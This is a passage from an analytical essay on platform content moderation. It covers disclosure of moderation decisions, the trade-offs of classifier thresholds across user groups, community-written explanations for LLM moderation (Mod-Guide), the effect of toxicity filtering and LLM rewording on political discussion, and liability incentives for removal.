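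A later ruling suggests which moderation details a platform must disclose and which it can withhold. Mekić had separately won an order for access to the data X held about him, backed by a €4,000 penalty. X handed over notes from its internal moderation system but blacked out large parts, saying those parts would reveal trade secrets. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) reports that the appeal judges read the full notes and went through X's reasons section by section. X couldn't show how telling Mekić that it had labelled his content unsuitable for work would help anyone evade its systems. But the judges let X withhold the exact times of automated actions, because the date was enough for Mekić and people who run bots could use the times to learn how fast X responds.

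The ruling applied data protection law, not Article 17, but the same test could work for notices. Telling a user which post the platform demoted, and under which rule, reveals much less than giving the classifier's score or the word that raised it. Word-level feedback can help users evade the filter. For example, Roblox users who could see exactly what the filter had blocked tried one version after another until something got through.

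Notices may also deter people. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that Facebook users' later comments changed after a removal with a notice, but found no change after silent hiding. The removal itself may explain part of that difference, but the result is still evidence against the idea that moderation works because it is secret.

### Raising the threshold for everyone

A platform can reduce wrongful flags by acting only on higher scores, but it then misses more violations.

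In January 2025, Meta narrowed its automatic scanning and relaxed some rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. Mistaken takedowns then fell, which helped people who would have lost harmless posts, but total removals fell too, so the drop doesn't mean Meta's filters improved. If a platform goes from 100 removals with 20 mistakes to 50 removals with 10, it has halved its mistakes, but a fifth of its removals are still wrong. Relaxing a rule also permits some posts that used to be violations, so violation counts from before and after the change don't measure the same thing.

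The strongest objection to looser enforcement is that it exposes minorities to more abuse, and platform-wide averages can hide this. Suppose a group makes up 2% of users, and abuse rises from 0.5% to 1% of what its members see, while everyone else stays at 0.1%. The platform-wide average rises only from 0.108% to 0.118%, even though abuse has doubled for that group. To settle the dispute over Meta's changes, researchers would need exposure figures for each group, measured with the same definition of abuse before and after.

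The objection is serious because minority participants in Chen and Lee's study wanted more comments removed than other participants did. It is weaker as a defence of the old filters, which missed much of the abuse in Dorn and colleagues' test and so would have protected people poorly even if strictly enforced. A platform can also hide abuse only from users who ask it to, so that someone whose post is misjudged loses some readers instead of all of them.

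### A different threshold for each group

Raising a filter's threshold equally for all users may still leave one group's posts wrongly flagged at several times the rate of another's. A platform could instead require a higher score before acting on posts from the group whose posts its filter scores too high.

In the earlier example, harmless posts from group B score half a standard deviation higher than those from group A. Here we also assume that A's violations average 2.5 standard deviations above A's harmless posts. The table shows what happens when the platform keeps A's threshold at 1.5 and raises B's to 2. The last two rows depend on whether the filter also overrates B's violations.

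| | Both thresholds at 1.5 | B's threshold at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A's harmless posts flagged | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| B's harmless posts flagged | 15.9% | 6.7% |
| A's violations caught | 84% | 84% |
| B's violations caught, if overrated too | 93% | 84% |
| B's violations caught, if scored like A's | 84% | 69% |

If the filter adds the same amount to the score of every post by B's members, the separate threshold for B removes the inequality completely. If it gives too high a score only to their harmless posts, that threshold lets through more of their abusive posts, and many of the victims could be other members of B.

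The platform also has to know or guess which group a post belongs to. A rough guess would still give most of the benefit. If the platform wrongly treated a fifth of B's posts as A's, it would flag about 8.5% of B's harmless posts, down from 15.9%. But a list of which users are probably Black or gay is dangerous because it could leak or a government could demand it, and the people on it may never have agreed to be there.

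The platform may not need such a list for dialect, because software can estimate dialect from the words of each post. That won't work for reclaimed slurs, because an insider and an outsider can write the same sentence. Users could disclose their identity, but an abuser could lie about theirs. Fixing the labels may be safer, since labellers called fewer tweets in African American English offensive when told the dialect.

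### Explanations written by the community

A platform can also give a language model explanations from people who know the speech it is judging. Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mod-Guide* with Hindus, the largest religious minority in Bangladesh, and the Chakma, the country's largest Indigenous minority.

Over a month in late 2024, 11 Hindu and 11 Chakma participants shared posts they found insensitive and explained why, drawing on scripture, rights documents and their own lives. The researchers collected 132 examples, 53 about Hindus and 79 about the Chakma. In one, a user from the Muslim majority mocked people who were guarding the idols in Hindu temples and offered to come if the idols needed breaking. Participants explained the role of idols in different schools of Hinduism. A collection like this can record several interpretations of a post, so it suits a community that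 disagrees about its own speech better than a single label does.

Mod-Guide uses retrieval-augmented generation. When someone enters a post, the program searches the collection for similar passages and sends up to two of them to GPT-4 with the post. GPT-4 then gives feedback in one of five roles, such as teacher, mediator or judge. The community can add or correct an explanation without retraining the model.

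One post told people who wanted the army to leave the Chakma's home region that they didn't know how little they knew. GPT-4 alone found nothing hurtful in it. With the explanations, GPT-4 called the post dismissive and suggested a more respectful wording, and a Chakma expert thought this answer was more accurate. A Hindu expert found most of GPT-4's answers without the explanations somewhat correct but shallow. With or without the explanations, GPT-4 missed an obscenity aimed at Indigenous women in another post.

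Two experts reviewed answers about only ten randomly chosen posts. Fifteen other raters, three of whom had helped with earlier stages, then chose the most useful of the five roles. Bengali and Indigenous participants preferred different roles (p = 0.01), while religion made no clear difference. The raters only compared roles with each other, so their choices can't show whether the explanations made the feedback more useful.

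A larger weakness is that Das and colleagues tested Mod-Guide on posts from the collection it searches, so it could often look up the explanation of the post it was judging. And since participants had chosen every post as insensitive, the test can't measure how often Mod-Guide would judge a harmless post insensitive. Mod-Guide was built to find harm that filters miss, but similar explanations of reclaimed slurs or dialect might also reduce wrongful flags. Testing that would require harmless posts the system had never seen.

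### What removal does to public discussion

Even a filter that made no mistakes would change what people talk about, because people discuss some subjects more angrily than others. In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024) devised a way to measure this change and applied it to 5 million political tweets from a random sample of US accounts.

They used a language model to turn each tweet into 768 numbers, which act as its position in a space where tweets with similar meanings lie close together. They then compared the whole cloud of tweets before and after removing the toxic ones, using a measure called the Bhattacharyya distance:

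distance = ⅛ (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) + ½ ln(det Σ ÷ √(det Σ₁ × det Σ₂))

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average positions before and after removal, Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the tweets spread out around those averages, and Σ is the mean of Σ₁ and Σ₂. The determinant, det, summarizes a spread as one number. The first term grows when the average moves, the second grows when the spread changes, and the distance is zero if removal changes neither.

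Removing every tweet with a Perspective API toxicity score above 0.8 took out about 3% of the tweets and produced a distance of about 0.7. To interpret that distance, Habibi and colleagues compared it with the effects of other deletions. Removing the same number of tweets at random had no effect. Deleting 4 randomly chosen topics out of the collection's 67 removed twice as many tweets as the toxicity filter but had about the same effect. The filter's effect was about 20% of the largest effect possible from deleting that many tweets. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 removed 10% of the tweets and had a larger effect.

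About 96% of the change came from a narrower spread, as the filter removed unusual tweets. The average hardly moved. Insults to politicians were affected most, but tweets about racism and Black Lives Matter were also among the most affected. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that algorithms flag people's accounts of experiencing racism.

Rude words alone might produce this result, so the researchers removed the parts of each tweet's position that distinguish toxic tweets from polite versions of them. The change shrank somewhat but remained substantial. It also appeared with other language models and toxicity scores, and in German and Italian tweets.

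The measure counts every kind of lost content equally. A rare conspiracy theory about Jews and a rare account of police violence both add to the spread, though most people would regret losing only the account of police violence. Habibi and colleagues chose this approach so that they wouldn't have to decide which views are worth keeping. They also left out how users react to removals. If abuse had been driving some users away, removing it might bring them back and broaden the discussion.

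### Rewording instead of removing

Habibi and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite tweets that scored above 0.5 for toxicity. The average score fell from 0.71 to 0.26, and replacing the tweets with the rewrites changed the discussion less than removing the tweets did. The advantage was greater at lower thresholds, because the most toxic tweets often contain little besides the insult. A statistical model predicted slightly more likes and retweets for the rewrites than the originals had received, but nobody tested this by posting the rewrites.

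The rewrites also scored 0.97 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to the originals, but Habibi and colleagues' own examples are less reassuring. One tweet thanked the Auschwitz museum for its "hospitality" toward Jews and added an obscenity about them. The rewrite replaced the obscenity with "I have strong feelings about this topic" but kept the thanks, so it was still antisemitic. Another rewrite turned an accusation against Muhammad into a remark that people have described him in various ways, which isn't what the user said.

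Rewording a post that a filter has misread doesn't correct the filter's mistake. A system that turned "I saw his ass yesterday" into "I saw him yesterday" would keep the meaning but erase the dialect, automating what creators now do to their own posts out of fear. Rewording makes more sense as a suggestion that the author can refuse, and for posts that really are insulting. Habibi and colleagues themselves warn that users may find rewritten posts intrusive or manipulative, and say that some content, such as direct threats, shouldn't stay up in any form.

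### Liability for what stays up

Legal risk can push platforms to remove more posts. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for designs that had addicted and harmed a young woman, and in New Mexico Meta lost a case over concealing what it knew about child exploitation in its messaging features. Section 230, a US law, usually protects sites from liability for what users post. The plaintiffs avoided it by suing over features such as autoplay, notifications and recommendations.

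Shapiro (2026), in *Meta and YouTube's recent losses in youth social media addiction cases*, fears that these verdicts will hurt artists and activists. Mike Masnick, the founder of Techdirt, asks whether the same features would harm anyone if the feed showed only paint drying. If they wouldn't, the harm comes from the posts, and a company worried about lawsuits has a reason to remove posts. One reply is that the verdicts concern design, so a company could switch off autoplay and leave the posts alone. The pressure to remove posts is clearer where a law requires platforms to look for illegal material. Software searching for child abuse material caught Mekić, who had criticised a proposal for such searches, and Leerssen treats the case as a warning about that proposal.

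Suppose leaving a harmful post up costs a platform $1,000 on average, and removing a harmless one costs it $1 in lost advertising. The platform saves money by removing any post with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If it also had to pay $1.87 for each wrongful removal, as X did for hiding Mekić, that cut-off would rise only to about 0.3%. A $100 payment would raise it to about 9%.
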